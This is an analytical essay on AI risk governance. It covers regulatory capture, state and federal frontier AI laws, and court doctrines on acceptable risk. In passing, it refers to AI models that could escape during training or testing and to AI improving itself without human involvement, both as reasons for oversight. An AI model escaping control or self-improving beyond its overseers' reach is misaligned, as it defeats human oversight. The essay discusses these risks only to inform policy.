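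Unlike most of these experts, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, fears that regulation would favor big companies over small ones. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). He repeated the charge when Dario Amodei proposed binding rules for frontier developers in November 2026. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses behind many small custom models cannot.

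Amodei had answered a similar complaint in August, saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or models well behind the frontier. These exemptions weaken the argument about costs, but they may leave some dangers uncovered. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify.

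Amodei's plan is not capture by Carpenter and Moss's test, because it has not become policy, but it could still be an attempt at capture. Sacks would need evidence that the plan burdens small companies more than safety requires and that Anthropic intended this. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to examine the plan's details, but it is not enough to show an attempt at capture. Companies that oppose regulation also have commercial interests, and a government that left AI unregulated at their urging could be just as captured.

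Groups other than AI companies might also try to influence an agency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, universities and others. These groups might press a central regulator to restrict AI for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe.

Other critics worry that companies will capture the voluntary schemes that exist in place of regulation, including the outside audits promised under the White House accord. Karpf focuses on evaluators who would work inside Anthropic's offices, where he has seen entry-level jobs advertised at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the staff beside them, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from the company's investors. He compares the arrangement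 to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron before the energy company collapsed.

Karpf's argument, like Olney's letter, is a prediction, not evidence of what evaluators have done. But the incentive he describes is real, and a company that pays for a voluntary evaluation can usually end it.

### Remedies where governments have tried them

Separating promotion from regulation has had mixed results. Five years after Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator, whose staff had largely come from the old agency and brought their habits with them.

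Dividing the offshore regulator changed even less. Carrigan finds that in 2012 the new leasing and safety bureaus still shared a New Orleans office and a computer system, and that planners had identified 49 ways the bureaus depended on each other. The Interior Department reunited them in July 2026, as Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*. Environmentalists saw this as a return to the conditions before the spill, but an energy lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026) said that the aim was efficiency and that oil companies had not pushed for the merger.

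Japan made a sharper break in 2012, when it created a nuclear regulator outside the economy ministry and restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2020 a reactor at Sendai had to shut down because its owner had missed a deadline for building anti-terrorism facilities, and in 2024 the regulator refused for the first time to let a reactor restart. The Fukushima disaster had also turned much of the public against nuclear power, so the new structure may not fully explain these decisions.

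Secure funding can help an agency hire its own experts. The national commission on the Gulf spill recommended charging companies that lease offshore sites to help pay for a safety agency, according to JURIST's *National Commission on BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill releases final report* (2011). A compulsory fee is safer than a voluntary payment because a company can't withhold it after a critical report. But politicians may still control the budget. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long collected most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but after a senator threatened it with a large cut in 1998, it overhauled its inspections along lines the industry had sought.

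Capture is easier to detect when regulators publish their reasons, but only if the important documents are published too. After the dispute over the reactor near Detroit, Congress required the expert committee's reports to be public. But until 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission withheld a mid-1960s study of the consequences of a severe accident. Public hearings were more revealing, and in 1972 they exposed doubts among some of the commission's own engineers about its rules on emergency cooling.

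Limits on job moves need enforcement too. Three senior employees at the offshore regulator ignored such limits to arrange consulting work for two retired colleagues. A ban on hiring from AI developers would deprive an agency of much of the expertise it needs. A waiting period before officials can join a developer would do less harm, though it might put off some applicants.

The FAA kept delegating work to manufacturers after the 737 MAX crashes, but in 2020 Congress required it to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing had given managers fewer opportunities to interfere with these employees, but that managers could still retaliate against them. Governments could similarly approve or choose the auditors of AI companies, but an auditor who depends on the company for pay or promotion would still have a reason to be lenient.

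## Legislatures, and what they should leave to agencies

It is hard to prove that an agency has been too lenient when no statute specifies how much risk is too much. A legislature can fix that tolerance in law, enact a number that forces an agency to act, or use a general phrase such as "adequate protection" and leave the agency to interpret it. The US Congress has done all three.

### Zero, one in a million and "adequate protection"

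In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which barred the Food and Drug Administration from approving any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. This set the tolerance at zero, and the agency could not weigh a tiny risk against a benefit.

Chemists later learned to detect much smaller traces, and laboratories found more carcinogens, so the clause banned more substances though its wording stayed the same. Pesticides caused the most trouble. The clause covered residues that became concentrated in processed food, while raw crops fell under a separate rule that let regulators consider benefits. A pesticide could therefore be legal on tomatoes and illegal in tomato paste. The clause also kept out new pesticides with a very small cancer risk while farmers went on using older and sometimes more dangerous ones.

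In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to disregard lifetime cancer risks below about 1 in a million from pesticide residues in food. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the statute's clause banning cancer-causing food additives allowed no such exception. Four years later Congress, without a dissenting vote, removed pesticide residues from the clause and instead required a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result." Congress did not put a number in the statute, but the EPA has generally taken this standard to mean a risk of about 1 in a million for substances that cause cancer, the threshold it had tried to use in 1988.

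In the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, Congress set a level of cancer risk that would trigger further regulation. The EPA first had to make industrial plants adopt the pollution controls that the best performers already used, and then check the remaining risk within eight years. If the person most exposed to emissions from a type of plant still faced a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million or more, the agency had to issue further standards.

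But Congress did not require those standards to bring the risk below 1 in a million, the level at which the EPA has to act. It required them to provide "an ample margin of safety". Under a benchmark it chose itself, the EPA presumes that a risk of up to about 100 in a million is acceptable before it considers whether plants could reasonably do better. An appeals court upheld this approach in 2008.

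The Clean Air Act's figure would be a poor model for AI because it concerns the risk to one person. Suppose an AI disaster that would kill 50,000 Americans had a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening each year. In a country of 340 million, each person's chance of dying in it over a 70-year life would be about 1 in a million, so the disaster would barely reach the Act's trigger. A statute on catastrophes would need to limit the chance of the event itself, as the Dutch flood standards do.

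### What California, New York and Illinois enacted

No American law on frontier AI sets a risk tolerance or requires anyone to act at a stated probability of harm. Legislators instead quantify the severity of a disaster and the size of the model. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws of California, New York and Illinois all cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

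That threshold is a trigger like the one in the Clean Air Act, but it measures how much computing went into a model, not how dangerous the model is. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models, while a narrow one misses dangerous ones.

Two earlier bills would have gone further and prohibited the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophe. They were California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025.

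| Law | Harm it covers | Main rule | Who decides how much risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | No release at an "unreasonable risk" | Developer, then a court |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No release at an "unreasonable risk" | Developer, then a court |
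| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Developer |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Aligned with SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents | Developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Closely follows SB 53 | The same, plus a yearly outside audit | Developer |

"Unreasonable risk" is no more precise than "adequate protection", and neither bill assigned an agency to define it in numbers. A company could not have known in advance whether a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster was reasonable. But the phrase would have let a judge disagree with the company about how much risk was too much. Under the laws that passed, the state can punish a developer for breaking its own framework but not for choosing a lenient one.

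Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which is also limited to large models.

New York's "unreasonable risk" test was dropped between the legislature's vote and the final law. A New York governor can negotiate changes with legislative leaders, sign the original bill and have the legislature pass the changes separately, according to KPMG's comparison of the three laws. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the result as harmonising directly with California's rules. The act also lost a requirement for outside audits after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence", according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

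Political scientists who study capture often lack a clear statement of what the public wanted, but here the legislature's first vote provides one. It suggests that legislators were willing to forbid an unreasonable risk until the governor and the industry bargained over the text, though the evidence isn't conclusive because the legislature also had to approve the weaker version.

Illinois later restored the audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that it was the first state to require them, in a law Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but companies do not have to publish a framework or undergo audits until a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits check only whether a company complies with its own standards, as do the outside reviews Anthropic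 already commissions.

The best defence of these laws is that legislators don't yet know enough to be more specific. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), which compares the three statutes, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says that policymakers may entrench bad policies if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws.

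This is a good argument against writing tests into a statute, because a test of hacking skill can be useless within a year. It is a weaker argument against stating a tolerance, because legislators, like developers, could do that before anyone can measure the risk well. They do need to know something about the benefits, which are also uncertain, so they might reasonably choose a provisional figure.

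Newsom now wants the state to do more. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, reports that he proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight, a cap on AI systems that improve themselves, and an emergency power to shut down AI. If the state wrote the baseline standards itself, it would take over part of a decision that SB 53 leaves to companies. But Newsom announced the plan on 18 November 2026 and leaves office in January, so whether it is adopted depends on the legislature and his successor.

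### Who would set the level under the federal proposals?

Congress has not passed a comparable law. On 29 September 2026, opponents blocked a bill to mandate safety reviews, the same day the White House announced its voluntary accord with AI companies.

The most detailed House proposal, the Great American AI Act, would leave developers to set the tolerance. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft in June 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework, issue a safety report before each release and report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Auditors licensed by CAISI would inspect these developers but would have no stated level of risk to audit against.

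A plan that OpenAI published the same month would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that the evaluators could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed a deadline. An agency with too few staff to meet its deadlines would have no effect on how much risk the public bears.

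Other proposals would move the decision to government. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block models. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to write "measurable, risk-based standards". Under the principles in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), no covered model could go on sale until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards. Her plan has no legislative text yet, and an aide quoted in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) said the means of enforcement would emerge from later discussions.

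*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper, proposes involving more agencies. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months and specify the safeguards for each. The paper models this approach on the government's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories. Federal examiners inside the companies would check whether the safeguards matched the hazard.

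A hazard scale of this kind would set the same capability thresholds for every developer, which nobody has done so far. The scale alone would not measure the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Agencies would implicitly choose how much of that risk to accept when they decided how strong the safeguards must be, and the paper does not propose that Congress instruct them on that choice.

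Amodei outlined five principles for legislation in his November essay. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises them:

1. Companies must assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, must test frontier models. The government may block a release, a training run or internal use that poses "an unacceptable risk to the public".
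3. Evaluators must work inside each frontier company with roughly the access an employee has.
4. A "speed limit" must prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successors.
5. The law should moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei's second principle would take the final decision away from developers, including his own company. It would also apply before release, which matters for models that can escape during training or testing. But he doesn't define "unacceptable". In the essay, he writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", which an official could read as 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. He asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive judgements. Under a fair process, officials would have to give reasons,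 but they would still have no standard for how much risk to allow.

The speed limit is easier to put into a statute. Legislators can choose a waiting period in days without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, and anyone can check whether a company has waited. But a waiting period limits risk only indirectly, because a company could wait the full period, learn nothing and proceed with a dangerous model.

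Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and their leaders have promised a comprehensive bill. President Trump could veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him. Of two academics Stanton interviewed, Steven Cohen expected a veto, while Shobita Parthasarathy thought Republicans might cooperate after seeing the consequences of inaction. The Cato Institute welcomed the threat of a veto as a reason to write a lighter law (Londono 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*).

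### Should federal law displace state law?

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject, and the dispute over preemption has shaped most of the federal bills. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would preempt state AI laws before he persuaded Trahan. Roll Call (2026) reported that their draft would preempt those laws for three years.

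Supporters of preemption want companies to face one set of rules. Cato's Juan Londoño argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. Obernolte and Trahan make a similar case in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Opponents of preemption fear that Congress will replace strong state laws with a weak federal one. In September 2026, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked the Senate to make federal law a minimum that states could exceed. It also wanted the government, not companies, to set binding safety standards. Some conservatives also object to preemption. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter".

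Dunne (2026), of George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, finds that the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois share definitions and core duties, and that each law adds a layer to the others. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws therefore doesn't describe them very well so far. It would become more accurate if California adopted Newsom's standards and other states wrote different ones.

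A developer can't easily train a separate model for each state, so if states are free to set stricter rules, the strictest large state may set the tolerance for the whole country. That would protect people in other states but also let California's legislature decide how much risk Texans run and which products they can buy. A national risk is a good reason for a national decision, but not for a federal act that preempts state laws without setting a level, because then no elected body would have decided how much risk is acceptable.

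Anthropic takes a position between the two camps. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that preemption "should be surgical", leaving states free to regulate matters such as child safety, according to Anthropic's summary. Anthropic would accept preemption of state safety rules only if the federal regime were at least as strict, The Decoder reports. This condition is sensible but hard to apply while no law states a tolerance. For example, a federal act might let an agency block models but not require audits, while a state law requires audits but gives no power to block models, and lawyers could dispute which is stricter.

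### What legislatures do better than agencies

The strongest argument for having legislatures set the tolerance is that voters can remove legislators who accept too much risk but can't remove an agency's officials. The US Constitution also limits how much of this choice Congress can delegate to an agency, though courts have seldom enforced that limit.

Statutes also last longer than executive decisions. President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety tests with a signature, but repealing a statute takes a majority in both houses and usually the president's consent. Developers planning data centres and forecasters estimating risk can therefore rely more on a statutory limit than on an agency's current guidance.

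The durability of legislation is a drawback when a rule turns out to be a bad one. Congress kept the Delaney Clause in force for pesticides for 38 years, long after most specialists thought it was doing harm. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration banned the dye Red No. 3 under a similar clause for colour additives because it caused cancer in male rats, although the agency did not think it caused cancer in people the same way.

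Legislators also do not always stand by a strict rule. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban saccharin, then the only widely available artificial sweetener in the United States, after it caused tumours in rats. Dieters and people with diabetes protested, and Congress suspended the ban later that year. Legislators might abandon a zero tolerance for AI risk just as quickly if it threatened a chatbot that a hundred million people used.

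### Vagueness, blame and delay

Legislators often choose vague words because they can agree on them. A cautious senator and a permissive one can both vote to forbid "unreasonable risk", though they would not vote for the same numerical limit. Their disagreement then passes to an agency or a court, where fewer people are watching.

Vagueness also protects legislators from blame. In *Power Without Responsibility* (1993), the legal scholar David Schoenbrod argued that members of Congress delegate hard choices so that they can take credit for a law's benefits and blame an agency for its costs. With AI they would face the same temptation. A senator who voted to let an agency block "unacceptable" models could accuse it of negligence after a disaster, or of stifling the industry if there was none. Senators would have to defend the limit themselves if they had voted for a specific one, such as a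 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year.

A more generous explanation is that legislators may not name a probability because nobody can yet estimate it well, and false precision could do harm. In Britain, at least, some legislators have noticed the gap. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weaknesses in British AI regulation, starting with the need to "define the harms and acceptable risks". The committee's members are MPs from three parties.

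Legislatures are also slow. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing in June 2026 that AI is advancing "at a lightning pace", while legislation "moves very slowly". New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act 18 months before it was due to take effect, and Anthropic rewrote its own policy several times in that period. A statute that named a particular test might have required developers to run it long after their models could all pass or fail it trivially.

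Legislative delay matters much less for the tolerance itself. People's willingness to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of mass deaths does not change with each model, though it may change over years as they learn what AI is good for. This suggests that a legislature should decide how severe a harm must be for the limit to apply, how likely that harm may be, and whether the limit applies to each model, each company or the whole industry. It should also say how cautious to be when estimates disagree, since an agency could otherwise loosen the limit by choosing the most optimistic estimate. The agency should write the tests, specify the safeguards, judge individual models and revise all of these when the evidence changes.

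### Approval votes and review dates

Legislators could vote on a figure calculated by an agency. Britain uses this method for its carbon budgets, which cap greenhouse gas emissions over five-year periods. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, an independent committee recommends a level, ministers propose one and explain any departure from the advice, and Parliament must approve it. An AI agency could similarly propose a tolerance and show how much it would delay products.

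An approval vote puts elected members on record without requiring them to do the calculations. But members usually can't amend the proposal and rarely reject it. The House of Commons last rejected secondary legislation, the kind of ministerial order that needs such a vote, in 1979. Approval may therefore become a formality unless legislators see several options and the reasons for each.

A legislature's inaction can preserve or block an agency's rule, depending on the law. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, a rule stands unless Congress passes a resolution against it, which the president can veto. The proposed REINS Act would stop a major rule from taking effect unless Congress approved it. The House passed versions of that bill several times between 2011 and 2023, but the Senate did not. If an agency set a strict AI tolerance, inaction would leave the limit in force under existing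 law but block it under REINS, where developers who wanted no limit would only have to delay a vote.

Congress wrote the Clean Air Act to allow for its own inaction. It told the EPA to report on how to handle the cancer risks that remained after the first round of controls, and specified that the one-in-a-million trigger would apply if Congress did not act on the report. The EPA reported in 1999, Congress did not act, and the trigger took effect. An AI law could likewise set a provisional tolerance that would apply if the legislature could not agree on another.

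A fixed review date can keep a numerical limit from staying in law after the reasons for it no longer apply, as the zero limit for pesticides did. SB 53 requires a limited review, in which a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. The department does not have to review how much risk is acceptable, because the law does not set a level. A review of the tolerance itself could be less frequent, perhaps every few years, with an earlier one after a serious incident.

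Some statutes expire unless legislators renew them, which forces a review but favors anyone who wants the law to lapse. If developers could release anything once a tolerance expired, they would gain from a deadlock. If the old limit stayed in force until the legislature replaced it, those who wanted a looser one would have to argue for it in public and win a vote.

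## Courts reviewing the tolerances that others set

A company that thinks an agency's limit is too strict, or a campaign group that thinks it too lax, can usually ask a court to review it. In judicial review, judges check whether the agency had the legal power to decide, followed the required procedure, had enough evidence and gave adequate reasons. They do not ask what level of risk they would have chosen themselves. If the agency failed any of these tests, they normally cancel the decision or send it back, and the agency has to decide again.

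Judicial review covers only public bodies. When a developer decides under its own safety framework that a model is safe enough to release, a judge has no official decision to review, although people the model harms may be able to sue the company.

### What counts as a significant risk

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace limit for airborne benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. The statute required OSHA to ensure, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffered material harm to health. OSHA assumed that no amount of a cancer-causing substance was safe, so it chose the lowest limit it thought industry could meet. Employers would have to spend about $266 million on equipment and roughly $200 million on first-year running costs, and about 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene.

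In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's limit on workplace exposure to benzene. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a plurality, the largest group of justices on the winning side but short of a majority. He held that OSHA could act only against a "significant" risk, because a safe workplace did not have to be free of risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol fumes significant.

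The second risk is a million times greater than the first, and Stevens left OSHA to choose a level between them. He agreed with the dissenting justices that this was largely a policy choice. OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability, and it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. But it had to show that exposure at 10 parts per million more likely than not posed a significant risk, and it had not made that finding.

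OSHA may have missed an easy way to show that the risk was significant. An industry witness had estimated that the new limit would prevent at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that is a risk of about 1 in 2,000 for each worker, close to Stevens's example of a significant risk. OSHA rejected the estimate as unreliable and said that it had to choose the most protective limit in any case.

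Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, objected that OSHA had good evidence that benzene was dangerous but no way to calculate how dangerous. He argued that requiring the agency to prove that the risk was significant made workers bear the burden of scientific uncertainty. Events partly supported him. The old limit stayed in force for another nine years, until OSHA readopted its new one in 1987, this time with numerical estimates of the risk. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the labor secretary also found in 1985 that there was too little evidence of a significant risk to justify lower dust limits in cottonseed oil mills, although medical experts unanimously recommended health checks for the workers there.

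Other courts have applied the test less strictly, so an agency can satisfy a court without publishing a number. Environmental Law Reporter (1982) records that when the NRC regulated waste from uranium mills, a court accepted that the agency had "implicitly established" a reasonable level of significant risk.

### Must the legislature choose the level?

Justice William Rehnquist agreed that the benzene limit was invalid but blamed Congress. He called the statute's feasibility requirement a "legislative mirage", which each member of Congress could interpret as they liked. In his view, Congress had avoided the hard question of when preventing a death costs too much, and had no right to leave it to an agency.

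Under the US Constitution, Congress may delegate a decision to an agency only if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Justice Rehnquist thought this rule kept important choices with elected representatives, gave agencies some guidance, and gave courts a standard for judging what an agency had done.

No other justice joined Rehnquist's opinion, and the Supreme Court has not struck down a statute on this ground since 1935. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), it held that Congress did not have to specify how much harm was too much when it told the EPA to set air standards that protect public health. In 2025 it rejected a similar challenge to a fund that subsidises telephone service. Congress could therefore probably tell an agency to prevent "unreasonable" AI risks and let officials decide what level of risk is unreasonable.

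The rule against excessive delegation can still weaken a vague statute. Stevens read OSHA's powers narrowly partly because he thought a broader reading might be unconstitutional. A court could likewise uphold a vague AI law but read it as giving the agency less power than Congress intended.

### Germany's Kalkar decision

Germany's constitutional court also required the legislature to make a choice, though a different one. In 1972 officials granted the first construction permit for a reactor at Kalkar, a fast breeder designed to produce more plutonium than it consumes. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The statute allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution that current science and technology showed to be necessary.

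In 1977, an administrative court in Münster thought plutonium was so dangerous that parliament had to decide specifically on fast breeder reactors. According to *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act*, a summary of the ruling, the court considered the licensing provision incompatible with parliamentary democracy and the separation of powers, and referred the question to the constitutional court.

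The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) upheld the provision. Its reasoning ran as follows:

1. Parliament must make the essential decisions itself in areas that affect basic rights.
2. Whether to permit nuclear power is one of these decisions, because it has such wide effects on citizens' freedom and living conditions.
3. Parliament had made that decision in the Atomic Energy Act, which covered fast breeders. It did not have to declare separately that it accepted their risks.
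4. Parliament could describe the required level of safety in general terms. A law that refers to current scientific knowledge becomes stricter as knowledge grows, whereas a rigid rule may hold safety back.
5. Officials could decide how much residual risk to accept at each plant. An accident had to be as unlikely as possible, and the worse the possible harm, the less likely it had to be.
6. Nobody can rule out every accident. Once harm is practically impossible by the standard of "practical reason", all citizens have to bear the uncertainty that remains.
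7. If new dangers emerge, parliament must reconsider its decision. Courts may not substitute their own political judgement in the meantime.

The sixth step places a risk on people who never agreed to it. The court justified this by arguing that demanding absolute safety would prevent the state from approving almost any technology. That is true, but "practical reason" doesn't specify whether an official should stop at 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. The terminology was also unhelpful, and Marburger (1981), a German legal scholar, complained that writers on nuclear law used a variety of terms for the remaining risk.

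The German judges required parliament to decide whether to use a dangerous technology, while Rehnquist wanted Congress to decide how safe it must be. The EU arguably made the first decision in its AI Act, which lets companies sell the most capable models if they meet certain conditions, but the Act does not specify how safe those models must be.

The Kalkar reactor was finished in 1985 but never operated. Parliament later reversed its decision on nuclear power and in 2011 passed a law bringing forward the closure of Germany's reactors. The constitutional court largely upheld that law too, in its *Urteil des Ersten Senats vom 6. Dezember 2016* (2016), again leaving the basic choice to parliament.

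### Deference to an agency's predictions

American courts have been similarly reluctant to reopen the decision to use nuclear power. In the 1970s the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, sent back NRC decisions to license two plants, partly because it was dissatisfied with how the NRC had examined radioactive waste. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed it in 1978 and condemned "judicial intervention run riot", as Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee* (1978) recounts. The Court held that judges could not demand more procedure than the law required, and added that Congress and the state legislatures, not the federal courts, should settle the fundamental questions about nuclear power.

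The dispute over waste returned to the Supreme Court in 1983. The NRC had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried waste would release no radioactivity. Ballotpedia's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* explains that the Supreme Court accepted this assumption because the NRC had disclosed the scientific uncertainty and made conservative estimates elsewhere. The justices held that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

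The NRC had made a prediction and explained it, whereas OSHA had made no finding about whether the risk was significant in the Benzene case, decided three years earlier. This difference explains the apparent conflict between the two decisions.

When courts defer to regulators, they can protect optimistic assumptions as well as cautious ones. The NRC's assumption that no radioactivity would escape was about as optimistic as possible. Nearly every estimate of catastrophic AI risk is at the frontiers of science, so a court might accept a lenient estimate from one administration and a strict one from the next, as long as each gave its reasons.

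### Keeping cost out of the definition of safety

In the summer of 1987 the D.C. Circuit made two rulings, a week apart, on whether an agency may consider cost when it decides what is safe. The first concerned vinyl chloride, a cancer-causing gas used to make plastics. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA had to set a limit that provided "an ample margin of safety". The EPA had required the best available pollution controls, which it expected to cut emissions by 95%. It estimated that uncontrolled plants caused up to 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living around them. With the controls, about one a year might remain, and the EPA did not decide whether that was safe.

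In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), an environmental group argued that the EPA had to ban all emissions of a pollutant if science could not identify a safe level. The agency argued that it could accept whatever level the best technology achieved. The D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments. It held that "safe" did not mean free of risk, but that the EPA first had to decide what was safe without considering cost or feasibility. The agency could then consider both when it set a stricter limit to provide a margin of safety.

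Travis and Hattemer-Frey (1988), in *Determining an acceptable level of risk*, describe the ruling as an order for the EPA to identify an acceptable level of risk. The judges left the figure to the agency, which in 1989 set a benchmark of about 100 in a million for the person most exposed.

The second ruling concerned changes that the NRC could demand at existing nuclear plants. In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule requiring that the benefits of such a change justify its cost. The court struck down the rule because it allowed costs to influence what counted as "adequate protection", according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987). The NRC issued a new rule in 1988 that considers costs only for improvements beyond that standard, and the court upheld it.

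But the court also let the NRC decide case by case what protection was adequate. The NRC may not refuse a measure needed for adequate protection because of its cost, but it can still conclude that the plant is safe enough without the measure. The strictness of the ban on considering cost therefore depends on how much protection the agency considers adequate.

### What Loper Bright changed

From 1984, American courts followed the Chevron doctrine, which required judges to accept any reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute by the agency that administered it. The Supreme Court overruled the doctrine in June 2024, by six votes to two, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and may take guidance from the agency's view but can't defer to it just because the wording is unclear.

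Suppose a law prohibits the "deployment" of dangerous models, and an agency applies it to a model that a developer uses only internally. Under Chevron, the agency would have won if its interpretation was reasonable. Now it wins only if the judge thinks its interpretation is the best one. The agency also has less freedom to reinterpret the word as developers find new ways to use their models.

Loper Bright matters less for the tolerance itself. It did not end deference to agencies on questions of fact, and it recognised that Congress can give an agency discretion, for instance with words such as "reasonable". Courts then enforce the limits of that discretion. Judges might still disagree about whether "unreasonable risk" grants discretion or sets a legal standard for courts to interpret. Congress could prevent this dispute by telling the agency to set the level "in its judgment", as it told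 the EPA in the Clean Air Act.

### How a court might review a limit on AI risk

Suppose Congress tells an agency to prevent any "unreasonable risk" of catastrophe from frontier models. The agency decides that no release may add more than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills more than 50 people. It then blocks a model it thinks would add a 2-in-10,000 chance, and the developer sues.

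A court reviewing an agency's decision to block a model would first ask whether the law allows it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes certain decisions of vast economic and political significance. Blocking a leading company's main product might be such a decision, so the agency would be much safer if the statute expressly gave it the power to block releases.

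The developer might also complain that the agency had ignored the model's benefits, such as faster medical research. If the law required "adequate protection", the agency could reply that the 1987 nuclear ruling kept such trade-offs out of the basic standard. A law that used the phrase "unreasonable risk" would support that reply less well, because people usually judge whether a risk is reasonable partly by what they gain from it.

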